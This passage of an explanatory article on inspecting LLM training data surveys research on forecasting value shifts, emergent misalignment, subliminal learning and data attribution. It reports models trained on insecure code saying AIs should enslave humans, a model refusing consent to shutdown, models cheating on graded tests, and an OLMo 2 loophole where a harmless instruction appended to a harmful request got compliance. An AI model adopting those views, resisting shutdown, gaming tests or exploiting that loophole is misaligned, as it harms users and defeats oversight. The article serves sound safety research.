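Both numbers are positive, but both values may not rise, because the two directions may share a component that almost any dataset would match, such as a tendency towards longer or more polished answers. The researchers therefore used only the order of the projections. Here they would predict that security will rise relative to adventure.

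The researchers checked each forecast by correlating the predicted order of the changes with the observed order. Most of the correlations were positive, which is better than chance, and activation differences gave the most consistent results of the methods they tried. A random 1 percent of a dataset, which would be about 2,600 of the Dolci pairs, gave similar predictions, so the signal must have been spread widely through the data. For the same reason, the method is poor at finding a small hidden batch, which would barely change an average over 260,000 pairs.

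### Where the forecasts failed

The refusal results make the positive correlations less impressive. A forecaster who knew only that a dataset would make a model refuse less could sometimes do about as well as the activation method by assuming that every value would move in line with its refusal score. In other cases the activation method did better, and unlike the refusal scores, it also predicts whether refusals will increase or decrease. Still, a good part of its success probably comes from detecting one general change.

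The researchers compared activations with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. Embeddings worked better for SFT overall, and activations worked better for DPO. The clearest difference was on a dataset of buggy code. Training on it lowered some of the model's safety-related values, but embeddings gave no useful prediction because the text consists of ordinary programming requests and answers. Activations gave a moderate correlation. What a model learns from a text seems to depend on how that model represents it, which a separate model's embeddings can fail to capture.

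The activation method failed on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Its forecast for DPO compares the preferred and rejected responses but doesn't account for what the model would have written itself. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that Olmo would become safer, but training made it less safe. Even the preferred responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written. The same problem arose in the example of the 450 answers recommending secure jobs, where the effect depended on how often the assistant already gave that advice.

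Another experiment used 16,000 Dolci pairs and then the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The swapped pairs, which favoured refusals, changed the model's values more, and more predictably, than the original pairs did. If only the difference between the two responses in each pair mattered, the two models would have changed by similar amounts in opposite directions. Olmo already leaned towards safety after SFT, and strengthening that leaning was easier than reversing it.

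Opposing examples within a dataset also seem to weaken each other. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, it became safer than when they used the whole set. This supports using averages. But training on the half that opposed the overall trend had a smaller, less predictable effect, so the coherence or quality of the examples must matter too.

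The method also doesn't predict how large a change will be. It could not have predicted that some of the other models in the study, trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport, would become openly hostile. The researchers call their prediction results "somewhat inconclusive" and think their approximations may be too simple. The method is useful for choosing which values to measure after training, but it isn't reliable enough to decide that a dataset is safe.

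### Screening with persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a related method for developers who care more about one trait than about a full ranking. The Olmo researchers took their SFT calculation from it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait such as sycophancy. To find it, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

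To screen an SFT dataset, the developer has the model write its own response to each prompt, then compares that response with the one in the dataset:

score = (*h*_dataset − *h*_own) · *d*_trait

Suppose two prompts ask for an opinion on a business plan, and the projections onto a sycophancy vector are as follows:

| Prompt | Dataset's response | Model's own response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan for a bakery | 5 | 4 | 1 |
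| A plan for a taxi firm | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The response about the taxi firm deserves attention first, because it differs much more from what the model would have written. A person reading the dataset would probably object to the bakery response, which is more flattering. But training on that example would change the model little, because the model would already have written something almost as flattering to the baker.

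The developer can average the scores to compare whole datasets, or sort individual examples and read the highest-scoring ones. Comparing datasets along a single direction avoids the assumption, needed for the value forecasts, that projections onto different directions are comparable. But a single score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. To forecast how sycophantic the model will become, the developer would first need to train the same model on several datasets with known scores and measure how sycophantic it becomes on each.

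Generating a new response to every prompt also takes a lot of compute for a large dataset. Dolci's SFT set for the Instruct model has 2.15 million examples, so at 500 tokens per response the model would have to generate over a billion tokens. If the trait is widespread, a small sample should be enough to estimate the average, but finding individual bad examples requires scoring the whole dataset.

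A vector may also measure something broader than its name suggests. Bhalla and colleagues found this with formatting, which is much easier to check than character. They trained simple detectors for five style features, including bold text, emoji and tables, and used one detector at a time to remove text from the Dolci pairs before DPO. Filtering with some detectors also reduced the other kinds of formatting, apparently because those detectors had learned to recognise decorated text in general. A vector for sycophancy could similarly respond to warmth or politeness. A developer who deleted every high-scoring example without reading any might produce a colder assistant that still tells people what they want to hear.

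## Training data whose effects its readers do not foresee

Reading the highest-scoring examples before deleting them would prevent some mistakes, but only if the reader can tell what an example will teach, and sometimes nobody can. In several experiments since 2025, fine-tuning models on narrow data changed their behaviour outside the subject of the data, in ways that few readers would have expected from the text. This is probably the most serious objection to inspecting training data, because it applies even if an inspector reads every example carefully.

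### Insecure code and general misconduct

In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the assistant's code had security holes. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). Anyone who read the data could have predicted that. But on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers (roughly, hostile or harmful ones) about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none.

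When a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The blog Astral Codex Ten adds that the model's suggestions for making money all involved theft and violence. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

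They also ran two comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so coding data in general was not the cause. Training on insecure code did not produce the effect either when the data presented the code as educational, for instance as part of a cybersecurity class.

The second comparison is especially difficult for an inspector. A program that scans responses for security holes could give both insecure datasets the same score, although only one of them made the model hostile. In that dataset, users asked for working code and got code with a hidden flaw, whereas in the other they asked for insecure code. Under the persona hypothesis, a person who would hide such a flaw is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. This would explain the result, but it is much easier to think of after seeing the model's answers than while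 reading thousands of coding tasks.

The size of the effect varies widely. The 20 percent figure comes from the original test's eight selected questions, not from ordinary use. On the same questions, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave coherent, misaligned answers only 4.5 percent of the time.

### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century outlook

In December 2025 Betley and some of the same colleagues described what they called weird generalisation. They trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model then behaved like a person of that period on other subjects too, and asserted that a woman's proper place is in the home.

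Nothing in this dataset is false or offensive. A search for opinions about women would find none, and a classifier for political or moral content would label every example neutral. But the examples all use out-of-date names, and the model seems to have inferred from this who was speaking. An inspector who noticed that the names were out of date might well have guessed the effect. This is easy to notice here because there is nothing else to read. A few hundred old-fashioned terms among two million fine-tuning examples would be much harder to spot, though they might also have much less influence.

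### Traits that pass through numbers

A reader of the bird names at least has a clue. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where the text seems to contain no clue at all, which they called subliminal learning. The experiment works like this:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
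3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often picks the teacher's animal. Cloud said in Hasson's Scientific American article that even the model that generated the numbers can't match them to traits better than chance.

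The main condition is that the teacher and the student start from the same initial parameters, as Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* explains. This is the case when both are copies of GPT-4.1. As the student learns to imitate the teacher's output, its parameters move towards the teacher's, so it also picks up other traits of the teacher. A model with different initial parameters associates numbers with animals differently, so the same training should not move it towards a preference for cats.

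The original traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Nature Asia. Later work suggests the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They measured how often the student's answers to 50 questions about animals mentioned the right animal.

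With a teacher that loved wolves, the student's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent in the best run with Qwen's standard system prompt (an instruction placed at the start of every conversation). When the researchers removed the system prompt for the test, the same student mentioned wolves only 12.9 percent of the time. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and a Llama model showed no effect with any animal tested. Shared ancestry between teacher and student is therefore not enough for a preference to transfer.

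The effect also depended on how the researchers trained the student. LoRA is a popular method that saves compute by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and training a small add-on to them. Subliminal learning appeared with medium-sized add-ons, weakened when they were very small or very large, and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. They could not check whether the same is true of the GPT-4.1 results because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

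An inspector's most useful precaution is to find out which model wrote any synthetic data. The Olmo 3 team used responses from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, which were not built from the same base model as Olmo. Olmo should therefore not pick up their traits through this channel, though it could still learn from what the responses say. A developer has more reason to worry when it trains a model on text from an earlier version or from another model with the same base. An inspector would then learn more from the instructions given to the model that wrote the text than from the text itself.

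### A direct test of prediction

Researchers had found only dozens of these odd cases, by hand or by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,575 datasets and tested how well people could predict each one's effect on a model.

The datasets cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, talking like someone from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed under criticism, and recommending academic careers over industry. Many of the datasets look ordinary. One consists of everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

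Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and gave each of them nine datasets. For each dataset, the researchers saw ten examples, could open the rest, and then chose which of the eight behaviours it would produce. One of the nine was an attention check that openly demonstrated the behaviour, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, made predictions for the same datasets.

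| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset produces | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour that the dataset was selected for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Ye and colleagues originally planned to count only one of the eight options as correct, so a random guess would have succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. They then found that many datasets produce several of the behaviours. It would be unfair to mark someone wrong for naming a real side effect, so they accepted any behaviour that the dataset produced. This made about four of the eight options correct on average, which is why random guessing succeeds 50 percent of the time.

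Reading the data did help the researchers. They gave about 106 correct answers under the generous rule, compared with the 84 expected from guessing, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. But the improvement is small for experts who knew that every dataset had a side effect and had a list of the possibilities. They also beat chance by more on the least natural-looking datasets (22 percentage points) than on the most natural-looking ones (7 points), and real fine-tuning data would presumably look natural.

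GPT-5.6 Sol's 86 percent is less impressive than it seems, because about 67 percent of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, and when GPT-5.6 Sol missed the main behaviour, it usually gave that answer. A person who always answered "resisting shutdown" without reading any data would have been right about 67 percent of the time, more often than the human experts were. Ye and colleagues think this side effect is common because the model before fine-tuning often answers questions about shutdown with a standard disclaimer or refusal, and almost any fine-tuning makes it more willing to engage. The 57 percent is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can get useful information from the data, since no single answer would score close to that.

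### How far the test applies to real training data

The human participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction and opened more than the first ten examples only 35 percent of the time. Professional auditors might do better, because they would have more time and could search the data or run a classifier. But they would not have a list of eight possible answers to choose from.

The datasets are unlike most real ones. Each has about 150 examples, all synthetic, while Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has over two million. Ye and colleagues found them by training a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. They also looked for datasets whose effects would be hard to predict, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often ordinary data has surprising effects. Such effects do occur outside experiments. Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

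Many of the effects are modest. For a behaviour that the original model never showed, a dataset could qualify if the trained model showed at least a weak sign of it in three responses, which could be about 3 percent of the 96 prompts in the test for threats. Some datasets also failed to produce their effect when Ye and colleagues trained the model on them again. A stronger model checked the first round of results, but it graded the same saved responses, so it could not have caught effects that arose by chance.

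The objection would be weaker if these effects were often accidents, because an inspector can't be blamed for failing to predict an accident. To test whether the effects came from the data, Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset. The two Llama models and three larger Qwen models ranged from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. For 72 percent of the datasets, the behaviour became significantly more common in all five.

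This suggests that most of the effects depend largely on the data. If so, the data contains something for an inspector to find, even if people cannot yet see it. But the result is weaker for effects that the AI auditors did not predict, which matter most here. Among datasets whose effects the AI auditors predicted correctly, 84 percent affected all five models, compared with only 53 percent of those whose effects no AI auditor predicted. More surprising effects seem to depend more on the model, and subliminal learning is probably the extreme case.

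### An ordinary explanation for emergent misalignment

How much a result surprises readers also depends on what they know about how models learn. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that when a model trained on insecure code or bad advice also behaves badly elsewhere, this is ordinary generalisation. The model behaves worst on questions it represents as similar to its training data, and less badly on those it represents as different.

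They measured similarity using the original model's activations, before any harmful training. For each dataset, they averaged the activations for all the training prompts to get a central point, ***c***. The distance of a new question with activation ***q*** is:

distance = 1 − (***q*** · ***c***) / (|***q***| × |***c***|)

The fraction is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the central point is (3, 4). A question at (4, 3) gives 24 / 25, so its distance is 0.04. A question at (4, −3) gives 0 / 25, so its distance is 1. Li and colleagues would expect harmful training to affect the answer to the first question more.

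They tested this on 822 questions that real people had asked chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.07 before training and −0.73 after, so closer questions usually got more harmful answers after training. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the model layer with the strongest correlation. Both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would for single questions.

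The format of the training data mattered too. One dataset, which also causes some misalignment, gives the assistant unpopular tastes. For example, when asked what music it likes, the assistant says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues rewrote this as a programming task in which a function returns the same sentence. They similarly rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice. On average, changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent. A reader who listed only the opinions in the data would have made the same list for both formats.

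Li and colleagues argue from their results that the model does not acquire a generally evil persona. When they simply instructed models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero, so the harmful answers did not cluster around any particular kind of question. This is a good argument against a persona that behaves equally badly everywhere. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 to 0.69, and a persona could also appear mostly in situations like those it was learned from.

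If data is already known to be harmful, this method would help an inspector decide which questions to test the model on after training. It is less useful for deciding whether the data is harmful, because the main distance measure uses only the prompts. Secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests would give the same distances, though only the insecure answers cause misalignment. The inspector also needs access to the model's activations.

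### How a known trait spreads

Other work suggests that these effects follow regular patterns. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually increases as the model gets better at predicting its harmful training data, as one would expect from ordinary learning.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give a more precise rule. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in others, such as cooking or home repairs. The two rates followed roughly this formula:

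Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the two subjects. With invented values of −1 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50 percent of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice about 16 percent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 percent, the home-repair rate would rise to about 34 percent.

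For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, one line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. When the researchers left a model out of the fit, the lines were less accurate for that model, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Sycophancy spread almost completely from one subject to another, so an inspector who finds flattering legal advice in a dataset should expect the model to flatter people about their health and money at a similar rate.

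To use the formula, someone has to train the model first and measure how often the trait appears in the original subject. The formula also can't identify a trait that nobody has thought of, so it would not prompt someone reading bird names to check the model's opinions about women.

The same study shows that a dataset's effects also depend on the training settings. A language model processes text through a series of layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues allowed training to change only the last three layers, the model could still learn to give unsafe medical advice, but it gave unsafe advice about other subjects less often. An inspector who has the dataset but not the training settings therefore can't fully predict its effects.

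Small features of the text, such as its length, can also matter, though few people reading for values would think to compare them. In experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the responses. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could shift the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

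Readers who know about emergent misalignment can also overestimate how broadly it applies. Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst reinforcement learning tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. Someone who remembered the insecure code experiment might have predicted that the model would misbehave generally. The model cheated readily on tests, but it was no worse than the normal version on problems that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It behaved badly on such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

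### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems that read training data may predict its side effects better than people do. The clearest evidence comes from *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which introduces more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

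To establish the answers, Chen and colleagues trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure, each with one bad option. In one question about sycophancy, a user who wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments asks whether this is a smart move, and the bad option praises their instincts. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose bad options significantly more often than before training, and if the increase was larger than harmless training would explain.

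The test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecasting system had not seen. The table gives each forecaster's AUC for predicting whether the failure would emerge. Guessing gives 0.5, as with membership inference.

| Forecaster | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, predicting its own change | 0.448 |
| 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past results | 0.682 |
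| GPT-5.6 Sol with four extra pieces of information | 0.785 |
| A simple statistical model with the same four | 0.801 |

The leading models did badly when asked directly. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time on a balanced set of questions, which is no better than chance. It did better in the study by Ye and colleagues, where the task was to pick an effect from a list, given that each dataset had one. Judging whether a dataset will have any effect, as the model had to do here, is closer to an auditor's real problem.

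In the best system, an AI agent searches and samples the dataset and writes a report on patterns that might corrupt a model. The report is then read again, and the data is scored on how consistently it pushes towards the failure in question and how strongly it pushes towards any failure at all. A statistical model combines these two scores with how often that failure emerged in earlier training runs and how often the target model already chose the bad options. The statistical model relies more on the score for any failure than on the score for the specific one, which fits the finding that bad data of a narrow kind can have broad effects.

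This system was right 69.7 percent of the time on the balanced set, but failures emerged in only about 22 percent of cases in the original test. At that rate, if the system were equally accurate on cases with and without failures, only about 39 percent of its warnings would be correct. A developer could still use the warnings to decide when to run more tests, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting datasets automatically.

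Chen and colleagues also used the system to choose which of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning set, to remove. All 1,000 had already passed content moderation. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining conversations showed less added misalignment than models trained on all 1,000. In longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The study used only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, so it is unknown whether the forecasts would work for preference training, reinforcement learning or a full-sized dataset.

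The forecasting system also needs someone to name the failure in advance. Deception and sycophancy are obvious candidates, but a developer fine-tuning a model on bird names would be unlikely to ask about nineteenth-century views on women. Ye and colleagues tested a situation closer to this one by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to suggest four possible side effects for each dataset without giving it a list. For 19 percent of the datasets, none of its suggestions matched the behaviour the researchers had selected the data for. Chen and colleagues propose using the score for general misbehaviour to flag datasets that might cause unknown problems, but have not yet tested this on kinds of failure that the system has never seen.

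## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

When a model does something unexpected, developers often want to know which of several million training examples caused it. A tool like OLMoTrace can find training text that shares wording with an answer, but the text that shaped the answer may share none. Data attribution methods instead try to estimate how much each training example contributed.

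### Influence as a change in loss

The classic method, influence functions, comes from statistics. It starts with a query, which is a prompt together with the answer the model gave. The model's loss on the query is low if it considers that answer likely. The influence of a training example is the rate at which this loss would change if the example had slightly more weight in training. Measuring influence directly would mean retraining the model once for every example, so influence functions estimate it from the finished model:

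influence of *z* on *q* = −∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

- *q* is the query, *z* is the training example, and L is the model's loss on either one.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number gives how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased.
- H is the Hessian, a grid of numbers that describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the parameters change. H⁻¹ is its inverse, which converts an example's pull on the parameters into the distance they would move.
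- The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, which gives a single number.

If the influence is negative, extra weight on the example would lower the query's loss and make the answer more likely. Some papers reverse the sign.

A hypothetical model has one parameter, θ, which is how strongly it recommends secure jobs on a scale from 0 to 10. Its two training examples, A and B, have strengths of 6 and 2. The loss on each is the squared difference from θ, so training settles on θ = 4. The query, an answer with a strength of 5, has a loss of (4 − 5)², or 1, and a gradient of 2 × (4 − 5), or −2. Each training example adds 2 to the Hessian, H, so H is 4.

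| Example | Gradient | Influence on the query |
|---|---|---|
| A (strength 6) | 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 | −(−2) × 1/4 × (−4) = −2 |
| B (strength 2) | 2 × (4 − 2) = 4 | −(−2) × 1/4 × 4 = 2 |

A supports the stronger recommendation and B opposes it. If A's weight rises from 1 to 1.1, the formula predicts that the query's loss will fall by 0.2, to 0.8. Retraining with that weight moves θ to about 4.10 and lowers the loss to 0.82.

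The formula does much worse if the developer removes A altogether. It predicts the loss will rise from 1 to 3, but θ drops to 2 and the loss rises to 9. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes, but developers usually want to know what would happen if they deleted data.

### Applying the formula to large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, it would have 49 billion billion entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 98 million terabytes. The formula also requires inverting the Hessian and computing a gradient for every training example under consideration.

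Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest one leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly. Another, called LESS, trains a small LoRA add-on, computes gradients only for the add-on's parameters, and compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with products of much smaller matrices. They also reduced computation by calculating each training gradient once for dozens of queries, and by preselecting passages that shared distinctive words with a query. These methods let them study language models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest models in earlier work of this kind were image models with 300 million.

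In one query about an AI's wish to survive, a person tells an assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America and contained the word "existing".

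For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The second described a man near death in a desert, and the third was a conversation between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. None of them argues that an AI should resist shutdown. Someone searching the corpus for opinions about AI might have found the first passage but would be unlikely to have looked at the others.

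If the estimates are right, a model can pick up something like a wish to survive partly from stories about people. But the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, and the researchers calculated influence for the pretrained model, so they could not measure what the fine-tuning data contributed. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus and probably missed more influential passages. They also found that a passage's estimated influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases were in the reverse order from the query, which would be surprising if the method picked up general themes.

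Grosse and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that influence functions for neural networks match the results of retraining poorly. They checked their estimates against a different quantity, which describes small changes near the model's current parameters. Their method could therefore estimate that quantity accurately and still poorly explain how the model came to behave as it does.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached a minimum. Their more fundamental criticism, which better approximations would not address, is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily come with a change in its behaviour.

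Researchers still use influence functions, sometimes to answer broader questions than which passage mattered most. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty on the sources of a model's social reasoning, which includes interpreting people's intentions and making everyday moral choices. They estimated how much individual documents influenced answers to benchmark questions, then added up the estimates across the data. Totals over many documents should be more reliable than single scores if the errors are random. Adding up the scores won't help if the method consistently favours documents that share words with the question.

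### Removing the top examples

A ranking of training examples by their influence on a behaviour is only an estimate. To test it, researchers remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and measure how often the behaviour occurs. They also need to repeat the test with the same number of examples removed at random, because almost any change to the data alters a model a little. If the behaviour becomes much less frequent after the targeted removal than after the random one, the top-ranked examples contributed to it. Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, so most of the evidence on attribution methods concerns later stages of training.

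### Influence on a concept

A single query is a poor stand-in for a value. If an assistant flatters someone about their plan for a bakery, an influence function may pick out training text about bread. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to avoid this by replacing the query's loss with a measure of the concept itself. They take a direction *v* in the model's activations, such as a persona vector for sycophancy, and measure how strongly the activation *a* points along it:

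concept score = *v* · *a*(*q*)

They then estimate how each training example would change this score instead of the probability of one particular answer.

One query was about revenge, and the model's answer recommended a black-market weapon while also mentioning identity checks and free speech laws. Standard influence functions traced this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept version, which used a direction for "evil", traced it to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

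Kowal and colleagues also show how this method relates to the persona-vector score, which compares the dataset's response with the one the model would have written. If they leave out the Hessian and ignore how the parameters affect the activations, the formula reduces to roughly that score. They also tried an even simpler "vector filter", which uses only the dataset's response. These are their times for scoring 1,000 examples:

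| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Persona-vector score | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

At these speeds, scoring the 2.15 million examples in Dolci's Instruct SFT set would take 29 days with Concept Influence and 34 hours with the vector filter. The first two times don't include computing the inverse Hessian.

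The test of the rankings used four fine-tuning datasets. Half of the examples were harmless, and the rest contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mathematical mistakes. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining made the model less "evil", as scored by a language model from 0 to 100. Training on only the top-ranked examples made it more so. On the insecure code data, a model trained on the full set scored about 1, while one trained on a selected subset scored roughly ten times higher.

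Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. Arithmetic errors don't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model worse in other ways. The methods that need less compute are therefore least reliable on the kind of data that human readers also misjudge.

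These tests were easier than a real investigation because half of each dataset was bad. The researchers also tried OpenAssistant, a real set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 percent were toxic. Training on all of the English conversations raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. When they trained on only the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest, the evil score was 0.8 and the instruction-following score was still 67.

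The method that needed the least compute did best here, but the differences in the evil score are tiny on a 100-point scale. Evil scores also generally rose with the amount of training data, so some of the benefit may have come from training on less data.

### A loophole in OLMo 2

The most thorough removal test of this kind concerns a behaviour that nobody planted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. After SFT, the model refused harmful requests almost every time. After DPO, it still refused plain harmful requests but sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". A standard safety test might miss this because it would use harmful requests without such additions.

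Their method represents each preference pair by the difference between the activations on its two responses, as the forecasts for Olmo 3's values did. It represents the change in behaviour in a similar way:

behaviour vector = activation on the response after DPO − activation on the response before DPO

They compute each activation with the model from before DPO and average it over the tokens of a response. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its difference vector and the behaviour vector. The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

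The method can also help discover behaviours. The researchers calculated scores for a random sample of user prompts and preference pairs, then grouped prompts with similar patterns of scores. In one group, DPO had taught the model to put titles in bold, and in another, to give longer replies to greetings. A third group contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before DPO but answered afterwards. A person still had to decide which groups mattered.

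To trace the loophole, the researchers averaged the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts that triggered it and used the average to rank all 378,341 preference pairs. Many of the top pairs were obviously faulty, because the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. These preferences came from GPT-4o, which the developers had used to choose the best of the responses they collected from 20 language models.

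Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top pairs and reran all of the DPO training. They measured harmful responses on 120 separate prompts that each combined a harmful request with a harmless instruction, sampling 100 responses per prompt. The model trained on the full dataset gave harmful responses 7.63 percent of the time.

| How they chose the pairs | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
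|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradients (LESS) | $320 | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Activation differences | $30 | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| A language model's toxicity ratings | $500 | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

Removing pairs by any of the three rankings worked better than removing them at random, so the rankings identified pairs that contributed to the loophole. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by activation differences, about 8 percent of the dataset, reduced the rate by 63 percent. The model's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

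The comparison between methods is less decisive. The random removals gave results more than a percentage point apart, so the smaller gaps between the other methods could be chance. The language model also rated how toxic each response was, and removing only 3,000 pairs based on those ratings cut the rate to 3.48 percent. The best activation result came from removing ten times as many. The ratings worked because the faulty pairs looked bad to a reader. Activation differences should be more useful when the responsible examples look innocent, but this case does not test that.

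The top 30,000 pairs were also not the whole cause, since the model almost never gave these harmful responses before DPO. The researchers got further by looking at which models had written the preferred responses. Some of the 20 source models appeared unusually often among the top pairs. A variant of the activation method identified the worst four, and removing all their data lowered the rate to 1.17 percent. Developers who use machine-written responses might therefore learn more by comparing the models that wrote them than by checking responses one at a time.

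The study covers one behaviour in one family of models, and removal tests on the Dolci pairs were less consistent. In an article on that work, Ai2 quotes Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a co-author of *Anatomy of Post-Training*, as saying that access to the individual responses let his team trace unwanted changes to the data points that caused them. The team's removal tests support this for refusals but not for the fan fiction.

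### Why the opposing examples lost

The researchers who followed Olmo 3's values through its training raise a more basic objection to these rankings, that every behaviour has a most influential example. They found that after DPO, Olmo 3 had begun to validate the beliefs of a user with psychosis. When they ranked the preference pairs by activation differences, the top pair favoured answering over refusing, which seemed to explain the change. But the bottom pair favoured refusing, and they could not tell from the ranking why the model had followed the first kind of example instead of the second.

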